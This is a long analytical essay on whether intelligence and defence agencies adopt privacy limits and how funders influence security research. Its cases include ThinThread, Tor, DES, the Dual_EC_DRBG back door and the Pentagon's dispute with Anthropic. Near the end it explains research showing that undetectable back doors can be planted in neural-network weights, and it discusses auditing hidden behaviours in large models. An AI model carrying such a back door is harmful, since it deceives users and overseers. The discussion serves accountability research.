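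ThinThread's supporters complained to a Defense Department hotline, which led to an audit. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004) partly supports their criticism of Trailblazer. It cites a July 2001 study, ordered by the House intelligence committee, whose reviewers found Trailblazer poorly executed and too expensive. The NSA's own inspector general had criticised excessive labour rates for Trailblazer's contractors. Many people asked the auditors not to name them because they feared reprisals from managers.

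The NSA rejected two of the audit's six recommendations, only partly accepted the other four, and complained that the draft contained wrong or misleading information. Its director said the world's most advanced experts in the field had assessed the situation and were confident in the agency's approach. The audit also cites an internal assessment from March 2002, which advised that ThinThread still needed basic documentation for its users and technical staff before deployment. This fits the NSA's view that the system was unfinished.

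The government released the audit in 2016 with most of the technical content blacked out. The legible allegations are about wasted money and neglected security needs. So there is good evidence that the NSA passed over ThinThread, which had privacy protections, for Trailblazer, which performed badly, but not that the protections were the reason. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006, after spending more than $1 billion by press estimates. ThinThread had cost a tiny fraction of that, so a low price is clearly not enough to get a privacy tool adopted.

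### Could software replace bulk collection?

In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, President Obama told the director of national intelligence to assess whether software could make it easier for agencies to collect information only on particular targets instead of in bulk. The question would have been familiar to ThinThread's designers. The director's office asked the National Research Council to study it, and the council published *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* a year later.

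The council's committee heard from intelligence officials and outside experts, examined how analysts use bulk data, and asked whether another method could give them the same information. It did not build or test any software.

The committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection when analysts need information about past events. Suppose the police identify a previously unsuspected bomber today, and the NSA wants to know whom he called last year. If it had collected only suspects' calls, it would have no record of his. Better software could help the NSA choose targets sooner, but it could not recover calls that nobody had stored.

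The committee did not find that bulk collection is necessary. It did not judge whether the lost information was worth the gain in privacy, which it considered a policy question. Its reasoning would also hold if phone companies kept the records instead of the government, since their files would show whom the bomber had called.

The committee was more hopeful about controlling how analysts use data after collection. It described automatic systems that would keep bulk data isolated, allow only approved kinds of search and log every use. TIA's privacy appliance was meant to do much the same job more than a decade earlier. The committee recognised that such controls could reassure the public only if people outside the agency could confirm that the controls worked.

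### Two limits that the NSA accepted

The NSA had already installed one such control on its bulk collection of Americans' phone records. From 2006, the court that oversees US foreign-intelligence surveillance allowed this collection on condition that analysts searched the records only with phone numbers reasonably suspected of links to terrorism. In January 2009, the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had broken this rule for nearly three years by checking incoming records against an "alert list". By then, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard.

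The following month the NSA installed software that blocked searches with unapproved numbers. In March the court went further and began approving each number itself, except in emergencies. Later that year it let the NSA approve numbers again.

This is an example of a security agency binding its own analysts by technical means. The software was a small burden compared with losing the programme, which the court could have ended. But the NSA ran the software and decided which numbers to approve, so by itself the software mostly gave the agency more control over its analysts. It also did not reduce the number of records the NSA collected.

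Congress imposed a stricter limit in 2015. Under the USA FREEDOM Act, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request only those within two steps of a number the court had approved. The agency had to build a new system for this, and it began operating that November.

The new arrangement did not use SPAR's encrypted search, so the NSA had to tell the companies which numbers it was interested in. Congress relied on separate institutions and a court order, which were available immediately and easier for legislators to understand, while SPAR's software was still at the pilot stage.

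In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting all the records it had received under the act because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to hold. It stopped using the limited system in early 2019. An official oversight board later found that the system had cost $100 million and led to one significant investigation. Because the system produced so little, the NSA's acceptance of its limits is weak evidence that the agency would accept similar ones on a programme it valued highly.

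### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon fought hard against limits on Claude, an AI model it valued, made by Anthropic. This was a procurement dispute, since the Pentagon was buying use of the model and had not paid Anthropic to develop limits on the state. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether agencies use the research they fund, but it shows what can happen when an outside party controls a limit and insists on it.

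Anthropic's terms for military users forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon accepted these terms. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon began to demand a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

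On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies working with the military could not do business with Anthropic. The label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments (Croxton 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

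Hegseth argued that elected leaders and military commanders, acting within the law, should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack might not have time for that. Michael also warned that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" from a hostile company, which might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war.

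Anthropic replied that it did not trust Claude to carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. It said it had never objected to any particular military operation. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two federal courts have reached different results, partly because the Pentagon acted under two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied the company a fair process. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She stressed that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

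In Washington, an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explained that this law has a broader definition and does not require a bad motive. At the hearing in May, two judges had worried about how unpredictable AI models are. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

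On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

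### How much a supplier can enforce

Anthropic's limits were weak even while the Pentagon accepted them, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

A supplier might try to solve this by building the limit into the software, but that would have strengthened the Pentagon's legal case. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could interfere with the model after delivery, and Lin ruled for the company partly because it had no way to do so. A company that could switch off forbidden uses remotely would look much more like a security risk. Training the model before delivery to refuse such uses would avoid remote access, but the Pentagon could still object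 that the model might refuse a lawful order by mistake.

Competition also weakens a limit that only one company imposes, because the military can buy from a rival instead. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A statute would apply to whichever model the military bought.

The penalty can also far exceed the lost contract. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if reinstated, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. CCIA is not neutral, since it represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, but other suppliers will still notice the penalty they might face for refusing.

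The Pentagon was right that a private company is an odd body to decide the limits of military power. Voters cannot remove its managers, and it could drop its principles for a large contract. These are reasons to give the decision to a legislature or a court, but they do not show that "all lawful uses" is a sufficient limit when the law has not caught up with the technology.

### What made adoption likelier

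| Limit | Who outside the agency could insist on it | Cost to the agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIA's privacy tools | Apparently nobody, once the projects moved to ARDA | Unknown | Perhaps dropped or reduced |
| ThinThread's encryption | Nobody | Disputed | NSA chose a system without it |
| Software lock on searches of phone records | A court that could end the programme | Low | NSA installed it in 2009 |
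| Leaving phone records with the companies | Congress and the same court | $100 million, for a programme of little value | NSA complied from 2015 |
| Anthropic's two limits on Claude | The company, through its contract | High, in the Pentagon's view | Pentagon refused |

The NSA accepted a limit in the two cases where an outside body had legal power over the programme. Those were also the two cases in which the agency gave up fairly little by complying, compared with losing the programme or with what the programme was worth. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of legal power from the effect of how much the agency had to give up. The test-ban treaties are some further evidence that a legal duty matters, since the nuclear powers accepted limits on weapons they valued very highly, but each government also gained a limit on its rivals.

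The US Census Bureau is a clearer comparison, though it is a civilian agency. Federal law forbids it from publishing information that identifies a person's answers. That duty was specific enough for the bureau's scientists to test whether they were meeting it, and their tests showed that the older methods did not protect people well enough. The bureau therefore adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, even though many researchers and some state officials objected to the loss of accuracy.

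Security agencies usually have vaguer duties, which they can often meet with training, written rules and internal approvals. An agency seldom needs encrypted search to comply with a rule that requires only that it respect privacy. It might need the technology if a court allowed it to search a company's records only on condition that it learned nothing about people who did not match the search.

Even a powerful court can restrain an agency only if it finds out what the agency is doing. The surveillance court could have stopped the NSA's use of its alert list at any time from 2006, but it did not learn of the violations until the government reported them in 2009.

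## Open code and outside testing as protection against the funder

A court that orders an agency to use a privacy tool needs to know that the tool works. If the agency also paid for the tool, it may have had a chance to secretly weaken it. Outsiders can guard against this without trusting the agency if the developers publish their code and the reasons for their design, and let anyone test the tool. This has worked well for Tor, the network that hides who is visiting a website, and less well for two encryption standards that the NSA helped to shape.

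### Why the Navy wanted strangers to use its software

Tor grew out of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory in the 1990s. Encryption could already hide the content of a message, but the companies carrying the message could still see where it came from and where it was going. Syverson's *A Peel of Onion* illustrates the problem with Alice, a petty officer staying at a hotel in "Repressia". If she visits sealiftcommand.com, whoever runs the hotel's network can guess that she works for the US Navy.

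Paul Syverson and two colleagues solved this with *onion routing*. Alice's software picks three computers, called relays, and wraps the route in three layers of encryption. Each relay can remove only one layer, which reveals where to send the connection next. Only the first relay can identify Alice and only the last can identify the website she wants, so no single relay can link the two.

The Navy could not keep this system for itself, because if only sailors used it, a connection from the network would identify the user as a sailor. Nor could the Navy run all the relays, because then only people who trusted the Navy would use them. As Collier explains in *The Secret History of Tor*, the inventors therefore had to win over the public, and in 1997 they met some of the "cypherpunks", activists who saw encryption as a way to take power from governments and large companies.

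Tor's potential users were unlikely to trust military software they could not inspect. Roger Dingledine, Nick Mathewson and Paul Syverson published Tor's design, including a list of problems they had not solved, and the developers made the code public. By 2026 more than four million people were using Tor at any given moment, according to *Tor is Powered by you* (arturom, 2026).

Syverson has also published research on Tor's weaknesses. Someone who controls both the first and last relays in a connection can match the timing of traffic at the two ends and work out who is visiting which site. If a spy agency controls *c* of the network's *n* relays, the chance that it controls both ends of a connection is roughly *c*²/*n*², so an agency with a tenth of the relays could trace about one connection in a hundred.

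An internet company may be able to see both ends of a Tor connection without running any relays. Syverson's *Basic Course on Onion Routing* (2015) reports that, for one sample of users and websites, the average chance of this was 38% in 2004, when Tor had 33 relays. By 2008 Tor had more than 1,200, but the chance had fallen only to 22%. Syverson, a Navy employee, thus published figures showing that adding relays had helped much less than people might have hoped.

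### Who pays for Tor

The Tor Project, the nonprofit that maintains the Tor software, publishes its accounts and posts explaining them. The posts include *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2018 and 2019 Finances* (2020), *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2020-2021 Financials* and *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2023-2024 Financials*.

| Period | US government share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 85% |
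| 2016 | 76% |
| 2017 | 51% |
| January to June 2018 | 70% |
| July 2018 to June 2019 | 42% |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | about 38% |
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 53.5% |
| July 2023 to June 2024 | 35% |

The US government's share of the Tor Project's funding has fallen unevenly, and much of that money does not come from security agencies. In 2023–24 the State Department supplied $2.1 million of the $2.6 million in government funding, mostly for work on evading censorship and making the network safer. No defence or intelligence agency appeared on the list of government funders that year. Two years earlier DARPA had supplied $610,530 through a project with Georgetown University, according to the Tor Project's *Transparency, Openness, and Our 2021-2022 Financials*. That was about a tenth of the Tor Project's revenue.

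### Does the money compromise Tor?

The journalist Yasha Levine obtained about 2,500 pages of correspondence between the Tor Project and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, the agency then responsible for US broadcasting abroad. Levine (2018) wrote that the documents showed Tor's staff filing monthly reports, taking orders from officials, and attending meetings and trainings with the CIA, the NSA and the FBI. He described Tor as "almost 100%" government-funded and concluded that it was a foreign-policy weapon that increased American power.

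Levine overstated the funding, at least for the years when he was writing, but he was partly right about Tor's purpose. The Navy wanted to protect its own people, and the State Department wants citizens of China and Iran to get around their governments' censorship. Tor can serve both aims and still protect an American from the NSA, because the relays treat everyone's traffic alike.

The more serious charge is that the developers built in a *back door*, a hidden weakness that lets anyone who knows about it bypass the protection. Levine himself rated the claim that Tor has no back doors for the US government "moderately true". *Fact-checking Pando's smears against Tor*, a reply to his earlier articles, objected that he and his colleagues had no technical evidence that Tor was unsafe, although anyone could look for such evidence by reading the code and running a relay. Its author, a volunteer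 who runs relays, accepted that funders might try to influence the direction of research, and wanted Tor to find other funding.

Tor was also accused of privately telling the government agency that runs Voice of America about a vulnerability in 2007, years before telling the public. According to Errata Security's *AskRob* (2018), the supposed vulnerability was a request for a new feature to make Tor's traffic harder to recognise, and its details were already public.

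Edward Snowden's leaks supplied much better evidence. In *Tor Stinks*, a top-secret presentation from 2012, NSA staff wrote, "We will never be able to de-anonymize all Tor users all the time." They could identify a very small fraction of users through manual analysis, but had never identified a particular user on request. The agency's analysts apparently had no back door in Tor that they could use.

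The leaked presentation is old, and only a few people at the NSA might have known about a very secret back door. The security blog ritter.vg sensibly treated the slides as a good indicator but not as proof. The slides also show that the NSA did not need to break Tor itself. *NSA and GCHQ target Tor Network That Protects Anonymity of Web Users* (Ball, Schneier and Greenwald, 2013) reported that the agency had attacked flaws in the Firefox browser that came with Tor, which could give it full control of a user's computer.

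Another leaked presentation mentioned efforts to "shape" Tor, which Ball and colleagues took to mean influencing its future development. In *Tor Stinks*, however, "shaping" means steering a target's internet traffic, and the word may have the same meaning in the other presentation. The NSA did not directly answer when the journalists asked whether it had tried to shape Tor's development or helped decide to fund it.

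### Checking the program as well as the code

People can read Tor's source code, but most users download a program that someone else has built from it. An intruder could tamper with the computer that builds the program, and nobody would find the change by reading the source.

Since 2013 the Tor Browser has used *deterministic builds* to prevent this. Anyone who follows the same steps with the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. If volunteers in several countries build the program and one copy differs, they know something has gone wrong. To escape notice, an attacker would have to corrupt all their computers in the same way.

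Syverson pointed out that this also protects experts who could build the program themselves. If only a handful of people use their own versions, those versions may make them easy to recognise. They are safer using the same program as everyone else, so they need a way to trust it.

Open code and outside testing offer strong protection against the funder because they work no matter who paid for the code, as long as people check it.

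### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

Cryptographers had learned much earlier how hard it is to judge a published design when the reasons behind it are secret. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, wanted a cipher that banks and civilian agencies could use. IBM submitted one, the bureau asked the NSA to assess it, and in 1977 the cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

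The full DES algorithm was public, including the eight tables it uses to replace small groups of bits with others, but nobody outside IBM and the government knew why the designers had chosen those tables. Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them.

In the 1990s, two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published *differential cryptanalysis*, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for patterns in how the results differ. It worked very well against some other ciphers but poorly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that the team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen DES's tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the tables would have given away a method that worked on other countries' ciphers.

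An internal NSA history, declassified much later, gives the agency some of the credit for strengthening the tables. It also reports that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two settled on 56. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could find a 56-bit DES key in about four and a half days on average. At the same speed, a 48-bit key would have taken 25 minutes, and a 64-bit key more than three years.

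The NSA's secret influence made DES more resistant to mathematical analysis but easier to break by brute force. This suited the agency, which had more computers than anyone else. Because the key length was public, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman could object to it immediately. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day, but the government kept the short key. The cipher's substitution tables were sound, though outsiders didn't learn why for nearly 20 years.

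### The unexplained constants in Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating random numbers. Computers need these to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. One of the standard's four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two constants, *P* and *Q*. The standard gave their values but did not explain where they came from.

A toy version shows why that mattered. Let *Q* be 5 and *P* be 10. The generator keeps a secret number, its *state*, which starts at 7, and then does the following (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23 each time):

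1. It raises *Q* to the power 7 and publishes the result, 17, as its random number.
2. It raises *P* to the power 7 to get its next state, 14, which it keeps secret.

If the person who chose the constants made *P* by raising *Q* to the power 3, they can raise the published 17 to the power 3 and get 14, the generator's next secret state. The next "random" number will be 5 to the power 14, or 13, and every later one is just as easy to predict. This works because the powers can be applied in any order, which is also why the agencies in the bank-robbery search could remove their layers of encryption in any order.

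With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret power by trial and error. The real method used points on an elliptic curve, where similar arithmetic works, and numbers nearly 80 digits long. It also discarded 16 bits of each result, but someone who knew the secret could try all 65,536 possibilities. Other people could not feasibly calculate the secret from *P* and *Q*, and they could not tell whether anyone knew it.

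The designers could have removed this doubt by using a fixed formula to scramble a public phrase into one of the constants, so that nobody could have chosen that constant to fit a secret. The standard described how users could generate their own constants, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, researchers at Microsoft, pointed out the possible back door in 2007. The method was also much slower than the alternatives, so few people had a good reason to choose it. Yet it remained in the standard for years. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used software library. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

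By then, the *New York Times* had reported that documents Snowden leaked appeared to confirm the suspicion. According to the newspaper, the NSA had written the standard and eventually become its "sole editor". Nobody has published the secret number, so there is still no proof that the agency has it. But the unexplained constants, the NSA's control of the text and its payment to RSA together make an innocent explanation hard to believe.

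A back door can also help someone other than its designer. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its products. An intruder had replaced the constant *Q* in Juniper's version of the generator. The intruder probably knew the new constant's secret, which would have allowed them to read customers' private traffic.

### How NIST tried to regain trust

In September 2013 NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it dropped the method from its recommendations the following year. It also asked a panel of outside experts, including Ron Rivest, to review how it made cryptographic standards.

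In July 2014, the panel reported that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers. The panel wanted NIST to be able to judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary. It did not try to end NIST's consultation with the NSA, which US law requires, because the agency knows a great deal about breaking ciphers. In its revised procedures, finished in 2016, NIST promised more openness and set out how the public could comment on drafts.

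That year NIST also invited cryptographers around the world to propose methods that would resist attack by future quantum computers. It had chosen DES's successor through a similar contest, won by two Belgians in 2000. This time it accepted 69 complete entries, published them and asked people to break them.

In 2022, outside researchers broke two entries in NIST's contest to choose post-quantum cryptography standards. Ward Beullens of IBM broke the smallest version of Rainbow, a finalist, in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE had survived more than four years of public scrutiny, so a serious flaw can go unnoticed for years even in an open contest. NIST published its first three standards from the contest in 2024.

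The contest left some doubts about the NSA. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had helped design several entries, sued in 2022 to obtain NIST's records of the agency's involvement. Outsiders could test the entries, but they could not see all the advice NIST received when it chose between them. Still, a contest like this makes it much harder to plant a back door, because the constants come from competing teams who have to explain them, and rivals gain prestige by finding a flaw.

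### What openness cannot protect

Public code and outside tests can show that a published result is sound, but they do little to show whether the funder influenced the choice of question. The Tor Project says that funders never offer it money to do a particular thing. It looks for groups that have money for the general area it wants to work in, then proposes its own plan. But it also values individual donations because they pay for "critical tasks that we can't convince a funder to care enough about", and reading Tor's code would not reveal which tasks those were.

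The funder also influences whose problems come first. In 2023–24, US money paid for better access to Tor from China, Hong Kong and Tibet, emergency help for users in Turkmenistan, and translations into Arabic, Chinese and Swahili. These worthwhile projects mostly concern censorship by foreign governments, which the State Department has more reason to fight than surveillance at home.

Outsiders also cannot test unreleased work. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for more than 15 years. In 2014, Carnegie Mellon's lawyers withdrew a talk on identifying Tor's users, and the public never saw it.

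A project with fully open code can still lose its funding. heise online's *US has stopped funding technology against internet blockades* reports that the main US office for internet-freedom grants gave out nothing in 2025. Tor spent $3.28 million of federal money in the year to June 2023 (ProcurementExpress, *The Tor Project, Inc*) and $1.93 million two years later (ProcurementExpress, *Audit 409129*, 2026).

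Private funders also bring problems. In October 2026 some of Tor's supporters wanted it to cut its ties with Mullvad, a company that sells private internet connections, because of a political donation by one of Mullvad's founders. Tor kept the partnership, which helps pay for its browser, but paused joint promotion, as isabela explained in *A statement on the Tor Project's relationship with Mullvad* (2026).

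### Why open code is not enough for AI

Openness is harder to achieve in AI because most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights rather than its code, and the weights depend on the training data and a great deal of computing. A volunteer can rebuild the Tor Browser on an ordinary computer and compare the files with the official release. Rebuilding a leading AI model would take all the training data and a data centre, and rounding differences might still produce slightly different weights.

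Weights also resemble the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, except that there are billions of them and even honest developers cannot explain most of their values. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, for some simple kinds of neural network, a dishonest developer could plant a back door that no practical test would find, even if the tester had all the weights and training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The developer would follow the training procedure exactly and tamper only with the random numbers it uses. Taking those numbers from a public source would prevent this trick, much as deriving the NSA's constants from a public phrase would have made them more trustworthy. The proof does not cover large language models, but it shows that publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that outsiders can find its flaws.

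Some AI research is easy to check. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, on models whose weights anyone could download, and the code was released. A sceptic could repeat the experiments without needing anything from DARPA.

Research under AI Forge may be much harder to repeat, even with open-source code, because teams may be studying companies' largest models. Suppose a team reports that its method finds 90% of the hidden behaviours in one of these models. Other researchers could check the code for mistakes and try the method on a smaller public model, but they could not confirm the 90% figure unless the company also gave them access to its model.

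An independent laboratory could hold an agency's secret model and run outsiders' tests on it, as NIST did with TrojAI's hidden models. Outsiders could then challenge claims about the secret model almost as easily as claims about a public one, if the laboratory could confirm that it had the same model the agency was using.

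## Institutions placed between the funder and the researcher

Outsiders can test published code whoever paid for it, but they cannot stop a funder from dropping researchers who annoy it. Some researchers therefore rely on an intermediary, a body between them and the funder that selects, pays for or supervises projects. An intermediary can protect them only if it has some power of its own. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs AI Forge's competition, seems to have little, because a Governing Council chooses the winners and NSF is only one of the programme's 13 government sponsors.

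Four questions help to show how independent an arrangement is: who picks the projects, who can stop publication, who can end the funding, and what happened when the funder was unhappy. The last is usually the most informative, because almost any arrangement looks independent while everyone agrees. Several of the best-documented cases involve civilian funders, who put much the same pressure on researchers as defence and intelligence funders did.

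### A grant with no buffer

OpenBSD is a free, security-focused operating system developed by volunteers. In 2001 DARPA gave the University of Pennsylvania a grant of more than $2 million to make open-source software safer. Jonathan Smith, a professor there, led the project, and OpenBSD's Canadian founder, Theo de Raadt, worked on it. The grant added the equivalent of four full-time developers to OpenBSD's 80 or so volunteers. Smith promised in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac (2001) that the code would be "freely available to everyone", so DARPA had little chance of keeping the results to itself.

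In April 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, a Toronto newspaper published an interview with de Raadt. He called the war a grab for oil and said he tried to convince himself that his grant meant "a half of a cruise missile doesn't get built". In *Canadian Programmer Says U.S. Cut Funding After Comments* (Lee, 2003), de Raadt said Smith told him a few days later that people had "expressed discomfort" with his remarks. By de Raadt's account, Smith then emailed him that the military had stopped the money and that work had to cease immediately.

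DARPA denied that it was punishing de Raadt. Its spokeswoman, Jan Walker, first described a normal review, then said that DARPA had cut off only a "hackathon", a meeting of 60 programmers planned for May in Calgary, and was still reviewing the rest. She cited "world events and the evolving threat posed by increasingly capable nation-states". When a reporter asked how such threats affected a meeting in Calgary, she declined to elaborate, according to Computerworld's *OpenBSD contract suspended because of 'world events'*. The head of Penn's computer science department said that agencies issued such orders "all the time".

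The timing still looks suspicious. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Federal funding abruptly cut for research project* (2003) reports that the review began days after the interview appeared and that DARPA had not scheduled it in advance. But nobody has produced a document showing why DARPA acted, and the project had only three months left. DARPA could stop the money without giving a convincing reason, and other researchers would have noticed.

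Penn stood between DARPA and de Raadt but did not protect him. De Raadt said that Smith had told him to "shut up", although a university spokeswoman accused him of seriously mischaracterising what had happened. Penn also cancelled the hotel for the hackathon, which incurred a penalty of 80% of the bill, or more than $20,000. De Raadt offered to pay the remaining 20%, roughly $5,000, so that the meeting could go ahead, but he said Penn would not let him. The spokeswoman could not explain that refusal, but said the university had done what it had to do once DARPA told it to stop.

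OpenBSD survived because it did not depend on the grant. De Raadt said the hackathon would go ahead on donations of $50 or $100, and most of the developers had never been on DARPA's payroll. The professional relationships seem to have survived too. *Experiences Enhancing Open Source Security in the POSSE Project* (Laurie, Maughan and colleagues, 2008), a chapter describing the work, lists one author as a DARPA employee.

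### Advisers who choose their own colleagues

JASON, a group of academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960, was in a much stronger position when it fell out with DARPA. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) described 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who spend six weeks each summer in California answering technical questions from five to ten government agencies. The agencies choose the questions, though JASON gets more requests than it can accept. JASON also picks its own members, whereas the Defense Department picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry.

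In late 2001 DARPA, which held JASON's main contract, insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it decided the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA cancelled the contract. Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002) reports DARPA's explanation that JASON had too many physicists and had not adapted to the world after the Cold War. One member, Roy Schwitters, called this "nonsense", and several thought DARPA really wanted some control over the group's agenda.

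DARPA's complaint had some basis. JASON had added biologists, chemists and computer scientists, but half its members were still physicists in 2011. That could have been a good reason for DARPA to ask for a wider range of expertise, but it does not explain why the agency had to name the new members itself.

Having several funders is much less useful if they all pay through the same office. DARPA's own contract with JASON was worth $1.5 million, and other agencies supplied the rest of the group's yearly budget of about $3.5 million. Those agencies paid through DARPA's contract, so when DARPA cancelled it, JASON risked losing all its funding.

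JASON's supporters in government found it another sponsor. A congressman asked two House committees to restore the funding, and the defence secretary's office asked the officials directly above DARPA to consider keeping the group. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) reports that those officials signed a $3.3 million contract with JASON in May 2002.

The members could take the risk because they were tenured professors who did this work in the summer. In 2004 JASON paid them $850 a day, or about $25,000 for a full six weeks, and Finkbeiner wrote that they could have earned ten times as much consulting for industry. If JASON had closed, they would have missed an interesting summer, but the government would have had difficulty replacing them as advisers.

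A similar crisis came in 2019, when Mike Griffin, the under secretary for defence research, abruptly refused to renew his office's sponsorship of JASON. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after US nuclear weapons, took it over temporarily. Congress overruled Griffin in its defence act for 2020, which required the Pentagon to make a new arrangement like the earlier ones, under a different office, as the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported. But a law that orders a department to use a body is of limited value if the department can decline to budget for it. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in the following year's budget, so the House added $3 million to cover its overheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

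JASON has outlasted many panels whose members the government chose. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside experts from such panels. Officials can end the group's contracts, but they can't replace its members one by one with people who agree with them.

### Independent advice that the public could not read

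JASON controls its own conclusions, but its sponsors classify or otherwise restrict most of its reports. Some have been released, including a 2020 study of how the Census Bureau could use secure computation to get more from its data. But in 2026 an agency tried to withhold even an unclassified summary from the public.

Congress asked JASON to study how plutonium ages inside nuclear weapons. The answer matters for the budget because the NNSA often cites ageing to justify making new plutonium cores, and it provisionally estimates that one of the two factories for them will cost $25 billion. JASON finished the study in March 2026. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the programme, requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act, the NNSA sent a copy with all the text blacked out. The group's *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026)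 points out that JASON's two previous studies of the subject had public summaries.

The NNSA released JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) on 7 August, three weeks after the group complained publicly. According to the report, the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly", and the problems seen so far "do not call into question present weapons performance". The document carries a label restricting it to the NNSA and its contractors because it concerns "critical technology". Its two pages of findings and recommendations contain no design details, so it is hard to see what an adversary would gain from them.

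The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the findings cast doubt on the NNSA's claim that it urgently needs new cores. That is a fair reading, but JASON also recommended building capacity to make cores in case ageing causes problems later, which the NNSA could cite in its own support. So the agency may have withheld the summary out of habit rather than embarrassment. Liang (2026) noted in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that the full report remains secret.

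JASON's position looks fairly secure for now. US law requires the NNSA to seek another assessment of plutonium ageing by 2030 and names JASON as the group to provide it, according to Civic Source's *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*.

### A fund with its own law

Congress has gone further for the Open Technology Fund (OTF), a nonprofit that develops and pays for tools to get around internet censorship abroad. The US Agency for Global Media, the civilian agency that oversees Voice of America, funds OTF. The agency corresponded with the Tor Project under its former name, the Broadcasting Board of Governors.

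In June 2020 Michael Pack, the new chief executive of the US Agency for Global Media, tried to replace the board of the Open Technology Fund (OTF). A federal appeals court blocked him the following month. Congress then wrote OTF and its purposes into the defence act for 2021, and has since set aside money specifically for the fund, including $43.5 million for fiscal 2024.

On 15 March 2025 Kari Lake, who was running the agency, sent OTF a letter ending its grant and citing new priorities. President Trump had signed a law continuing OTF's funding that same day, as Open Technology Fund's *Complaint* (2025) points out. OTF sued five days later. What followed shows how an agency can resist a clear legal duty for more than a year:

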